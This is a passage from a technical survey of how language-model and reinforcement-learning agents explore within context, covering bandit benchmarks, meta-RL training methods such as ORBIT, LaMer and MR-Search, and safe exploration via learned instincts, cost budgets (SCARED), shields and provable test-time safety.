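*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit. One arm paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and the models usually had 100 pulls. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways: whether the story was about buttons or advertisements, whether it included a hint to explore, whether it listed past pulls or gave each arm's average so far, whether the model had to name one arm or give probabilities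 for all of them, and whether the model reasoned step by step.

The usual failure was to settle on an arm early and never go back to the best one. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 20 runs, each with 500 pulls. Extra pulls don't help an agent then, because it can't learn that an arm is good without pulling it. With a few prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way: it kept pulling all the arms about equally and never used what it had found.

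The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with the hint, the reasoning and the averages. In a longer test of 200 pulls, it ignored the best arm throughout the second half in 3% of 40 runs, about the same as the hand-designed UCB method. With the raw list instead of the averages, it did so in 12%. The difference is only about four runs, but it suggests that GPT-4 needed the averages computed for it, which is harder to do in environments more complex than a bandit.

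Those results are now out of date, and current models can learn a lot from their own experiments. *ExplorationBench* (2026) includes a small programming language whose manual is wrong about 31 hidden rules. In its best run, Claude Opus 5 spent four rounds testing programs and then solved 89.0% of new tasks. Without feedback from the language, none of the ten systems tested got above 11.0%. Exploration was still unreliable, as another of Opus 5's three runs ended at 49.0%.

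It is less clear how much the models gain from choosing their own experiments. In *ExplorationBench*, nine of the ten systems did worse when they had to repeat the experiments from their own best run instead of choosing new ones, but each system's single repeat was compared with the best of its three runs. In *CrashGym* (2026), which simulates market crashes, access to experiments improved the average decisions of all four models tested, but experiments the models chose were not clearly better than a fixed mix.

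Models can also misjudge how much to explore. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory and 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The readings were noisy, so it could be useful to remeasure a promising candidate instead of testing a new one. On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% on repeats and often picked its winner from a single reading.

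All five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ended up with a worse candidate than a simple script that makes small changes to its best find so far and re-tests it at a fixed rate. The comparison favours the script somewhat, because the researchers chose that rate afterwards as the one that had worked best. The three models that re-tested heavily repeated fewer measurements when they had a list of untried candidates, so they probably re-tested partly because they had run out of new candidates to propose.

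Prior knowledge can also hinder exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested small models on bandits whose arms had helpful or misleading names. On one three-armed version, Qwen3-32B's normalised regret (the reward lost to bad choices) was almost zero with helpful names but 0.79 with misleading ones, where it tried only 1.7 arms on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the arms, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27.

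Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*, the closest test to the repeated attempts in the rest of this section. In one game, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Over five or ten attempts per game, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 improved by about 23 points. The top human players reached a higher peak score than Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1) and tried more varied strategies, though their average over all attempts was lower. The agents sometimes stopped looking for a better strategy once they had one that partly worked.

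These benchmarks tested finished models, so their results can't show what in a model's training made it explore. To find out, researchers have to train the same model in different ways.

### Three attempts, one reward

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORBIT, which applies the RL² recipe to language models. The agent gets three attempts at the same puzzle, and the full transcript stays in its context window. The reward is the number of successful attempts, from 0 to 3, with no credit for partial progress.

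For each puzzle, the agent plays four runs of three attempts, and the training algorithm compares how many attempts succeeded in each run. Suppose the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so training makes the actions in the best run more likely and those in the worst run less likely. If the best run failed its first attempt and then succeeded twice, training also reinforces the moves in that failed attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt alone, so a failure earns 0. That can't be above the average, so training never reinforces the failed attempt, even if the agent learned something useful from it.

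Say that exploring lowers the chance of success on the first attempt by $c$ and raises it by $g$ on each of the other two. The expected total then rises whenever

$$2g>c.$$

Wasted moves in a good run get as much credit as useful ones, so training depends on useful moves appearing more often in good runs than in bad ones.

RL² got stuck when it was trained on the same kind of total reward in Norman and Clune's experiments. A language model may be less likely to get stuck because it can already use some of what it finds. A failed first attempt also loses little reward in many of these puzzles, as it did for AdA.

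### Results on two new games

Lin and colleagues trained the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, an open family of models from Alibaba. The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, with 512 puzzles for each game. They tested the models on a maze and Mastermind. In the maze, the agent sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves per attempt. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt at a three-digit code, and after each guess it learns how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place.

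The comparison agent had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games. These are the success rates on the third attempt for the model with 8 billion weights, over 256 puzzles per game:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt in both games, while the ordinary agent's soon levelled off or fell. Averaged over the two games, the largest ORBIT model matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, a much bigger model from December 2025.

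Larger ORBIT models improved most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the largest could do worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that the larger models use the first attempt to gather information. However, for this comparison the researchers chose the version of each model that scored best on the third attempt at the test games, which would favour this pattern.

Mastermind and the maze are both new-family tests, but Mastermind is fairly similar to the training games. Like Wordle, it involves guessing a hidden sequence from feedback about which symbols are right and which are in the right place. The maze is less like the training games, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training was 10 percentage points there, compared with 38 on Mastermind. Both games are well known, so Qwen3's pretraining data very likely included descriptions of them.

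A score of 59% on Mastermind is a big improvement for a small model, but it is low for this game. Each code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possibilities. A short program that lists the codes and crosses off those the feedback rules out would almost always find the answer within the six guesses of the first two attempts.

### LaMer: earlier successes count for more

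*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a closely related method, LaMer, two months earlier. LaMer also gives the agent up to three attempts, but stops as soon as one succeeds. In its usual setting, success on the second attempt is worth 0.6 times as much as success on the first, and success on the third 0.36 times as much. After each failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The outcome of the next attempt determines the reward for the reflection.

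Lin and colleagues describe a concurrent method as a discounted variant of their own, citing *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The citation looks like a mistake, because PACEvolve involves no meta-learning and LaMer fits the description much better. PACEvolve, like Go-Explore, is designed by hand, and it uses a language model to search for better equations or code. Yan and colleagues found that models keep returning to ideas already in their context, so their program tracks how quickly the remaining gap to the target is closing. When progress stalls, it can erase the recent history and restart from an earlier point, or borrow from a parallel search.

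Jiang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and gave the ordinary agents the same number of attempts per training update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another. These are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, for LaMer and the strongest ordinary method:

| Task | Training | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
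|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (a simulated online shop) | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

These tests stayed within the range of difficulty used in training. Jiang and colleagues also tested the agents outside that range by adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper. Both agents did worse, but LaMer was still ahead at the hardest levels, by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper.

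Another experiment trained agents on four kinds of household chore in a text simulation and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for agents given ordinary training. For putting away two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. The test chores were new only in a weak sense, since the training chores included heating an object and putting it away.

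### MR-Search: trying again without being told the score

The agents described so far could see whether an attempt had worked. An agent that looks up answers to questions usually can't, because the person asking doesn't know the answer. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues built MR-Search for this case (*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, 2026). The agent searches a copy of Wikipedia, gives an answer, writes a reflection, and then searches and answers again. During training, each attempt earns a reward if its answer is right, plus credit for right answers in later attempts. After training, the agent gets no reward and has to judge for itself whether its last answer was right.

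Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two collections of questions and tested them on new questions from those two and from five others. The new questions from the training collections are a within-range test, and those from the other five are closer to an out-of-range test, though the kind of task is the same. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 46.0% correct, against 42.1% for Search-R1, the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 3 billion weights, the scores were 41.4% and 34.7%.

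These scores compare MR-Search's third answer with Search-R1's only answer, so MR-Search had two more attempts. Xiao and colleagues therefore also gave extra attempts to Search-R1, which hadn't been trained with them. It barely improved when prompted to reflect and try again, and it still scored lower than MR-Search when they took the most common of several independent answers.

### Better exploration, or better use of retries?

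An agent can do better over several attempts by exploring better, so that its early attempts reveal more. It can also do better without exploring better, by remembering what worked, avoiding what failed, or varying its behaviour enough to succeed by chance.

A control group that tries again without any memory can rule out luck as the cause of improvement. Li and colleagues ran this control on models without extra training. Between early and late attempts, Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points with access to its full history, but by only 0.3 without it. Claude Opus 5's score rose by 11.4 points with the history and fell by 5.1 without it.

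Jiang and colleagues report no such control for LaMer. They need one because they count a task as solved if any attempt solved it, so varied behaviour helps even if the agent learns nothing. LaMer's behaviour varied more than the ordinary agent's. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a 44.1% chance per attempt would give an 82.5% chance of success within three, which is more than LaMer's 74.4%. Real boards differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts without learning would succeed less often than that. Still, the rise in the table doesn't prove that LaMer learned from its failures.

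Changing what LaMer can remember provides better evidence. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it had only its written reflections, but 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary agent, when it had only the record of its moves. The content of the memory clearly matters, but this looks more like better use of retries than better exploration, because the whole Sokoban board is visible from the start, so the agent has no hidden facts to find.

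ORBIT worked without prompting its models to write reflections. Its models could reason before each move, whereas Jiang and colleagues had turned that mode off for LaMer, so LaMer may have needed the reflections to give its models room to reason.

Lin and colleagues measured success on the third attempt by itself, which luck alone can't raise above success on the first. Remembering a solution can, though. Imagine an agent that stumbles on the answer a quarter of the time and then repeats it. By the third attempt, its success rate would be

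$$1-0.75^3\approx 0.58,$$

about the same as ORBIT's on Mastermind, without any improvement in how it explores.

Lin and colleagues measured exploration directly, by counting the new states (squares, in a maze) that an agent visited on its next attempt after failing. After one failure, the original model visited 1.64 new states, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. After two failures, the numbers were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. ORBIT explored the most, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for most of the increase. The comparison is a little uneven, because the agents failed on different puzzles.

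In the most informative ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method), Xiao and colleagues trained MR-Search with repeated attempts and a reward for each answer, but without crediting earlier attempts for later success. The larger model's average score fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, barely above Search-R1's 43.5% in this comparison. Nearly all the gain over Search-R1 therefore depended on crediting attempts for their contribution to later ones. Earlier attempts could have contributed through a wider search or a more useful reflection, and the ablation can't separate the two.

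Another version of MR-Search was more like First-Explore in that it gave no reward for answers in the first two of four attempts, which left the agent free to use those attempts to gather information. The score rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set of questions that need long searches, but the average on the seven ordinary collections fell from 46.0% to 44.2%. Withholding early reward seems to help when the agent has a lot to find out, but otherwise to waste attempts.

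LaMer's results fit this pattern. Its first attempts were worse than the ordinary agent's in Minesweeper and Webshop, which both hide information, but not in Sokoban. LaMer also did best in Minesweeper when later successes counted for nearly as much as early ones. The weaker first attempts may be a result of exploring, although an agent that trains for later attempts might also get less practice at succeeding the first time. There is good evidence that this training teaches agents to use their retries, but weaker evidence that it teaches them to explore better.

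### Harm while exploring

None of the three training studies measured harm done while exploring. An agent that hits a mine in Minesweeper loses only that attempt, and may benefit because it now knows where one mine is. MR-Search could do little damage, since it only reads a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

As a possible use of ORBIT, Lin and colleagues describe an agent that probes a company's unfamiliar software tools on its first attempt and works reliably by its third. Unlike a puzzle, a company's records may not reset after every attempt, and ORBIT's reward does not account for damage to them. Training with a cost budget, which counts harm separately from reward, would account for this damage.

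## Safe in-context reinforcement learning: the SCARED experiments

An outer loop can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, or it can set a limit that the agent has to stay within. Djordje Grbic and Sebastian Risi used a penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), an early attempt at meta-learned safety. They tried to build an artificial counterpart to the inborn fear that Lehman describes in animals. SCARED, a 2026 system, sets a limit instead, and its developers tested it in environments where the dangers were new to the agent.

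### An evolved instinct

Grbic and Risi's simulated agent is a point on a flat square. It starts in the middle and has 20 steps to reach one of four goals, each towards a different corner. It can't see the goal, so it has to work out the location from its reward, which rises as it gets closer. The square also contains four hazard zones, and the agent loses 10 points for every step inside one. Eight range-finders measure how close the zones are.

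Two networks control the agent. The learner proposes a movement, with some random noise so that it explores. The instinct gets the same inputs and produces a movement of its own, plus a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for each of the two directions of movement. This number sets how much of the learner's proposal gets through:

$$\text{movement}=s\times\text{learner's proposal}+(1-s)\times\text{instinct's movement}$$

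Suppose the learner's proposed movement is 0.1 to the right, towards a hazard zone. If $s$ is 0.2 and the instinct's movement is 0.05 to the left, the agent moves 0.02 to the left. Where there is no danger, $s$ can stay close to 1 and the learner can explore freely.

While the agent practises, reinforcement learning changes only the learner's weights. The instinct changes only in the outer loop, a simple form of evolution. Each generation has 480 agents. The best tenth become parents, and their offspring are copies with small random changes to both networks. An agent's score is its reward in one episode after practice, minus penalties for any steps it took in hazard zones while practising. Guessing the goal wrongly during practice therefore doesn't lower the score unless the agent enters a hazard zone. Norman and Clune later suggested a similar penalty for First-Explore's explorer.

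In the final tests, each agent practised for 4,000 steps and then updated its weights once. The distance score below is the agent's distance from the goal, summed over an episode and counted as negative, so 0 would be perfect and an agent that never moved would score −12.7.

| Agent | Distance score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved learner with evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
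| Ordinary reinforcement learning from random weights | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved learner with its instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random learner | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The second row matters most for the safety claim because meta-learning without an instinct was just as safe, so the penalty in the outer loop was enough to produce caution. This version usually failed to get near the goals, though its results varied widely. The instinct let the agent learn something while still being careful, mostly by steering it away from the zones instead of stopping it.

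We can't tell from these results how the agent would behave elsewhere. The four goals and four hazard zones were the same in training and testing, so the experiment didn't test new tasks, even ones within the training range. Evolution had thousands of chances to fit the instinct to those particular zones, and the agent could sense them before entering, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar building would have neither advantage.

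### A cost budget for every episode

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the harder case, in which the hazards are in different places in each task and the agent can't see them. Its agent, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), follows the RL² approach, using a transformer as a memory that holds costs as well as rewards.

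Costs are what turn an ordinary reinforcement-learning task into a constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for this kind of problem. After each action, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle. The user sets a cost budget $\delta$, the amount of cost allowed per episode. With $G(\tau_k)$ as the total reward in episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ as its total cost, the goal is

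$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right]\le\delta\;\text{ for every episode }k.$$

The limit applies to each episode separately, so an agent can't make up for a harmful first episode by being careful later. This is stricter than limiting the average harm across episodes. With 50 episodes and an average limit of 5, an agent could cause 250 units of harm in the first and none afterwards.

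However, the limit applies to expected cost, an average over many possible runs. An agent that causes no harm in nine runs out of ten and 50 units of harm in the tenth has an expected cost of 5, so it satisfies a budget of 5. Limiting only the average may be acceptable when the harm is minor damage, such as scuffed paintwork, but not when it is injuries.

### One price for going over budget

The standard way to solve such a problem is to penalise cost using a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. With a separate limit for each episode, each would normally need its own multiplier. Moeini and colleagues found this awkward because they would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable.

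They use a single price instead and charge it only on the amount by which an episode goes over budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\right]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\;\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\right)$$

With a budget of 5 and three episodes with expected costs of 8, 4 and 2, only the first episode exceeds the budget, so the penalty is $3\lambda$. Without the "max", the three differences would be 3, −1 and −3, which add up to −1. The two episodes under budget would more than offset the one over it, and the agent would receive a small bonus instead of a penalty.

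Training alternates between improving the agent's behaviour under the current penalty per unit of cost and adjusting that penalty. The penalty rises or falls in proportion to how far the worst episode's cost is above or below the budget. In this example it would rise, because the worst episode exceeds the budget by 3. Moeini and colleagues' implementation uses the costs observed in sampled episodes, since the true expected costs are unknown.

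The agent also receives its remaining budget as an input, which starts at $\delta$ in each episode and falls whenever the agent incurs a cost. The researchers vary the starting budget during training so a user can later ask for more or less caution without retraining the agent.

### What the theorem leaves open

Moeini and colleagues prove that this training procedure has the right resting points. A resting point is a combination of behaviour and price at which neither would change any more. The argument has two steps:

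1. If any episode were over budget, the price would still be going up. At a resting point, then, every episode is within budget.
2. Behaviour that stays within budget pays no penalty, so its score is just its reward. The behaviour at a resting point has the highest score at that price, so no other behaviour that respects the budget can earn more.

They also prove the converse, that every best solution to the constrained problem is a resting point if the penalty is high enough. Both results assume that rewards and costs are bounded and change smoothly with behaviour, that at least one behaviour meets the limits, and that the penalised version of the original problem has the same optimum as the constrained one.

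The theorem doesn't show that training converges, and Moeini and colleagues leave a full proof of convergence to others. It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible behaviour for each penalty weight, but a real network learns in small steps and may get stuck, as RL² did in Norman and Clune's experiments.

Another gap is that the constrained problem is about a task the agent has never met, but the agent can practise only on training tasks. Even perfect training would show only that costs stay within budget on those tasks. The theorem gives no limit on the harm in a new task, so the evidence for safety there comes entirely from experiments. Other researchers have tried to guarantee the safety of every policy that an agent tries while adapting.

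### Hidden obstacles and new speed limits

The simplest test is a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles and one goal. The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own position. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. It has 30 steps per episode and 50 episodes in the same grid.

Two simulated robots, Point and Car, face a similar problem in continuous space. They can sense their own position and movement but not the goal or the obstacles. In the other two tests, simulated walking robots called HalfCheetah and Ant incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit that differs between tasks.

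In the grid and robot navigation tests, goals and obstacles tended to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. The probability of placing one at distance $d$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-0.5d}$ in training and $e^{0.5d}$ in testing. On the nine-by-nine grid, this puts the goal in the outermost ring of squares about 18% of the time in training and 62% in testing.

These are out-of-range tests, because the setting that controls the layout is far from its training value. But the shift is moderate, since any test layout could also have appeared in training. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely as the number in the exponent grows, but at 0.5 they still overlap a lot. The speed tests are within-range, because they use new limits from the same range as in training.

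SCARED did well on all five tests. As it gained experience of a task, its reward rose and its cost fell. It also got more reward when it had a larger budget, which shows that it adjusted its behaviour to the budget and had not just learned a fixed level of caution.

Most of the exact figures come from a follow-up by members of the same team, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They reran SCARED on the same five benchmarks, with somewhat wider ranges of speed limits and grid budgets, and added a safety check called a shield. Before each action, the shield predicts how much cost would follow from several options and makes an option less likely if that cost is more than the remaining budget. These are averages per episode:

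| Test | Budgets tested | SCARED: reward | SCARED: cost | With shield: reward | With shield: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 to 15 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 5 | 252.8 | 1.84 | 154.3 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0 to 5 | 247.8 | 1.34 | 324.4 | 0.34 |

SCARED alone reached the goal in about 62% of the grid episodes, at an average cost far below the average budget of 8. With a budget near 1, it reached the goal in fewer than 10 of the 50 episodes alone and in more than 40 with the shield, which suggests that SCARED was often needlessly cautious. In HalfCheetah, however, the shield reduced the reward by 39%. Its predictions were least accurate there, which probably made it too cautious.

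### How strong were the comparison agents?

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other agents. Safe AD (safe algorithm distillation) is a transformer trained to imitate a hand-designed safe learning algorithm, using records of that algorithm gradually improving at a task. If the transformer can predict what such an algorithm would do next, it should improve in the same way on a new task. The other two agents, MAML with a penalty for cost and SafeMeta, change their weights during the test. SafeMeta's designers intended it to stay safe at every stage of adaptation.

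Safe AD learned the grid, but more slowly and less well than SCARED. With the Point and Car robots, its reward improved but its cost did not fall. In the Ant test, its cost rose and its reward fell with experience. It also failed to use its budget sensibly, and in the grid it earned less reward when allowed more cost.

Penalised MAML did not become both safe and competent in any of the tests. SafeMeta earned good rewards in the speed tests but did not reduce its violations. In the follow-up, SafeMeta's cost in HalfCheetah averaged around 6 with a budget of 1. Neither agent changed its behaviour when the budget changed.

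The difference in memory may explain much of this. SCARED can look up where it hit something three episodes ago, whereas SafeMeta and MAML keep only what their weight updates have captured. SCARED also did poorly when the researchers cut its context from 1,500 steps to 150 steps, or five full-length episodes in the grid.

The comparison gave Safe AD some advantages. In the grid, it used about four times as much experience as SCARED and a network about four times as large. But it had poor examples to imitate, as Kwon, Moeini and colleagues later showed in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They replaced the learning records with records from a hand-written teacher that searches for the goal, remembers where it incurred a cost, and explores less as its budget runs down.

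Safe AD then reached the goal in 49% of the later Car episodes, up from around 5%. Its reward in the speed tests rose from negative values to 207 in HalfCheetah and 351 in Ant. The new experiments also used more training tasks and different settings, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement. Still, some of SCARED's original lead over Safe AD probably came from the weak records rather than a general advantage of learning by reward over imitation.

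The teacher is also the closest thing in these studies to a hand-written baseline. In a larger grid, it went over budget in about 5% of its episodes, compared with 23% for the network that imitated it. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the teacher ran on the training layouts and the network ran on the reversed ones. The researchers didn't run the teacher on the test tasks or compare it with SCARED, so we don't know whether SCARED explores more safely than a simple program that never steps on the same obstacle twice.

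### Learning about danger by meeting it

A hidden obstacle looks exactly like free floor until the agent hits it, so the agent can't recognise one in advance. SCARED's cost therefore falls because the agent remembers the obstacles it has hit and avoids them later.

An agent can hardly avoid hitting obstacles when it first explores a test layout. As a rough estimate, if the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 80 squares around the start, an agent that entered ten new squares would hit three obstacles on average and have about a 2% chance of hitting none. In the actual test layouts, the squares near the start are safer than this, but those near the edge, where the goal usually is, are more dangerous. The agent's training is also misleading, because the edge was the safer area in the training layouts.

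Moeini and colleagues plotted the average cost of each episode and, for each budget, the cost of the worst episode. The average fell with experience, and the cost of the worst episode closely followed the budget. The worst episode was therefore probably an early one, and SCARED probably used most of its budget while exploring. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget, so by the researchers' standard, SCARED mostly succeeded even at the start.

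But the budgets were large, up to 10 collisions per episode in the grid and 10 to 50 units of cost for Point and Car. An agent that wandered over evenly spread obstacles for all 30 steps would collide only about nine times, so a budget of 10 hardly restricts it. Staying within a budget of 1 or 2 is much better evidence of caution, but SCARED rarely reached the goal at those budgets.

The shield did not remove the early harm. For Point and Car, the shielded agent at first incurred more cost and earned more reward than SCARED alone. Its cost fell below that of SCARED alone in the third episode for Point and the second for Car. In the grid, the average cost was still 2.4 in the tenth episode and fell to 0.6 by the fiftieth. The follow-up also relaxed the safety condition, so that the budget limited the average cost over all episodes rather than the cost of each one.

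Agents have to learn speed limits in a similar way. The hand-written teacher runs a little faster every 25 steps until it incurs a cost, then slows down, so it has to break the limit at least once to find it. The networks that imitated it had much lower costs after the first episode in both speed tests, presumably because they had found the limit by then.

Average costs can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the Safe AD experiments, Kwon and colleagues counted how often an agent went over its budget. In Ant, Safe AD's average cost was 5.6, below the average budget of 7.5, but it went over budget in 36% of episodes. The researchers then tried increasing the penalty on cost after any episode that went over. This version went over budget in 18% of Ant episodes, but by about twice as much. The penalty starts at zero in each new task, so it offers no protection in the first episode.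 The researchers did not count how often SCARED went over budget.

Experience doesn't always make the agent safer, either. Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded agent with a memory of about 20 episodes, then ran it for 100 episodes in the Point and Car tests. Between episodes 20 and 100, Point's success rate fell from 64% to 34% and its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. Car's success rate fell from 91% at episode 20 to 4% at episode 50. The agent's memory never held more steps than in training, so something else about the longer run must have caused the decline. SCARED's own tests stopped well before that point.

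### If one collision is fatal

Suppose that a collision destroys the robot, and its owner will accept a 1% risk of this per episode. If each collision has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01. With 25 obstacles spread evenly over 80 squares, stepping into an unknown square carries a risk of about 31%, or 31 times the budget. The first step would be less risky in the edge-heavy test layouts, but the risk would still be several times the budget, so an agent that solved the constrained problem perfectly would hardly ever move.

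More training can't fix this, because the agent lacks the information it needs. SCARED becomes safer by learning from mistakes it survives, so it can't improve after a mistake that destroys the robot. The grid tests didn't include this case, because they never set a budget below 1. The speed tests included budgets close to zero, but even the shielded agent sometimes exceeded them.

SCARED is better suited to small, repairable harm, such as bumps, wasted fuel or wear on a motor. A few scraped skirting boards on a cleaning robot's first day would be acceptable if the robot then stopped scraping them. Somebody still has to define the cost and choose the budget, and the agent has to detect each cost when it occurs. Moeini and colleagues say their method doesn't protect against hazards missing from the cost signal, and they recommend human oversight alongside it.

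An agent needs some warning of a fatal hazard before it makes contact. Grbic and Risi's agent got this warning from its range-finders, and its outer loop could learn what the readings meant by letting simulated agents hit the hazards. The same approach could work in new places if the signs of danger stayed the same, as a steep drop looks similar on any mountain. Neither set of experiments tested this, because Grbic and Risi never moved the hazards, and Moeini and colleagues moved them but gave the agent no way to see them.

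## Meta-learned agents with proofs of safety at test time

SCARED's theorem covers only its training tasks, so the evidence for its safety on a new task comes from experiments. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy (rule for choosing actions) their agent tries on a new task, including the first, satisfies the safety constraint.

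At each step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 and a separate safety score between −1 and 1, where negative scores mean harm. The constraint value $V_c$ of a policy is its expected total safety score, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A policy is feasible if $V_c\ge 0$. Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration as trying only feasible policies.

Like SCARED's budget, this limits an average, so a feasible policy can still do a lot of harm in some episodes. Harm late in an episode also counts for little. With $\gamma=0.9$, a collision at step 50 has about half a percent of the weight of one at the start.

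### A library of policies and a cautious one

Training takes place in a simulator, where the agent may violate the constraint as often as it likes:

1. Draw many tasks from the training distribution and keep a smaller set of representatives, so that nearly every task is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If the set covers too little of the distribution, draw twice as many tasks and try again.
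2. For each representative, learn a policy that earns close to the most reward possible under the constraint, and record its reward and constraint value.
3. Learn one more policy that is safe on all the representatives with a margin $\xi$, meaning that $V_c\ge\xi$ on each. One way is to keep improving a policy on whichever task it currently violates most. Record how this cautious policy does on each representative too.

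On the new task, the agent doesn't know which representative it is facing, so it finds out by elimination:

1. Pick the policy in the library with the highest recorded reward as the candidate.
2. Run only the cautious policy for a while. If its average results differ too much from those recorded on the candidate's task, the new task must be a different one, so discard the candidate and pick another.
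3. Otherwise, use the candidate in a small share $\alpha$ of episodes and the cautious policy in the rest, and keep comparing the results with the predictions.
4. Raise $\alpha$ each time the predictions have held up for long enough, until the agent uses the candidate almost all the time.

The first share has to be safe even if the candidate turns out to be terrible. If $v$ is the cautious policy's recorded constraint value, then, leaving out small error terms, the share is

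$$\alpha_1=\frac{v}{v+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $v=1$, this is 1/21. The results collected so far guarantee only half the recorded margin, or 0.5, and no policy can have a constraint value below −10. The worst possible mixture therefore has a constraint value of

$$\tfrac{20}{21}\times 0.5+\tfrac{1}{21}\times(-10)=0,$$

which is just feasible.

But the agent chooses between the two policies only once, at the start of an episode. In about one episode out of 21, the candidate is in full control, and nothing yet rules out harm at every step. The mixture counts as safe because the other 20 episodes make up for that harm. This does not protect a robot that a single collision would destroy.

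The inner loop is also largely hand-designed. The outer loop supplies the policies, but Ni and Kamgarpour wrote the procedure for testing and mixing them. This makes their agent a weaker example of learned exploration than RL² or SCARED, but keeps its behaviour simple enough to prove things about.

### The theorem

Let $C$ be the number of representatives needed to cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the training distribution to within $\varepsilon$, and let $K$ be the number of episodes on the new task. The theorem assumes that:

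- some policy has a margin of at least $\xi$ on every task in the family
- the representatives are close enough together, with $(8L+18)\,\varepsilon\le\xi$, where $L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$
- the training procedures find the policies described above
- the new task comes from the training distribution.

Then, with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C$, every policy $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ is feasible on the new task, and

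$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_k)\big]_+\;\le\;\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{C K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi}\right).$$

Here $V_r$ is a policy's expected reward and $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy. The left side is the regret, the total reward the agent loses by not using $\pi^*$ from the start. The $+$ means only shortfalls count, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Because the first term grows with $\sqrt{K}$, its contribution per episode halves when the agent plays four times as many episodes. The second term is a fixed loss per episode, which remains because the library's policies are only nearly optimal.

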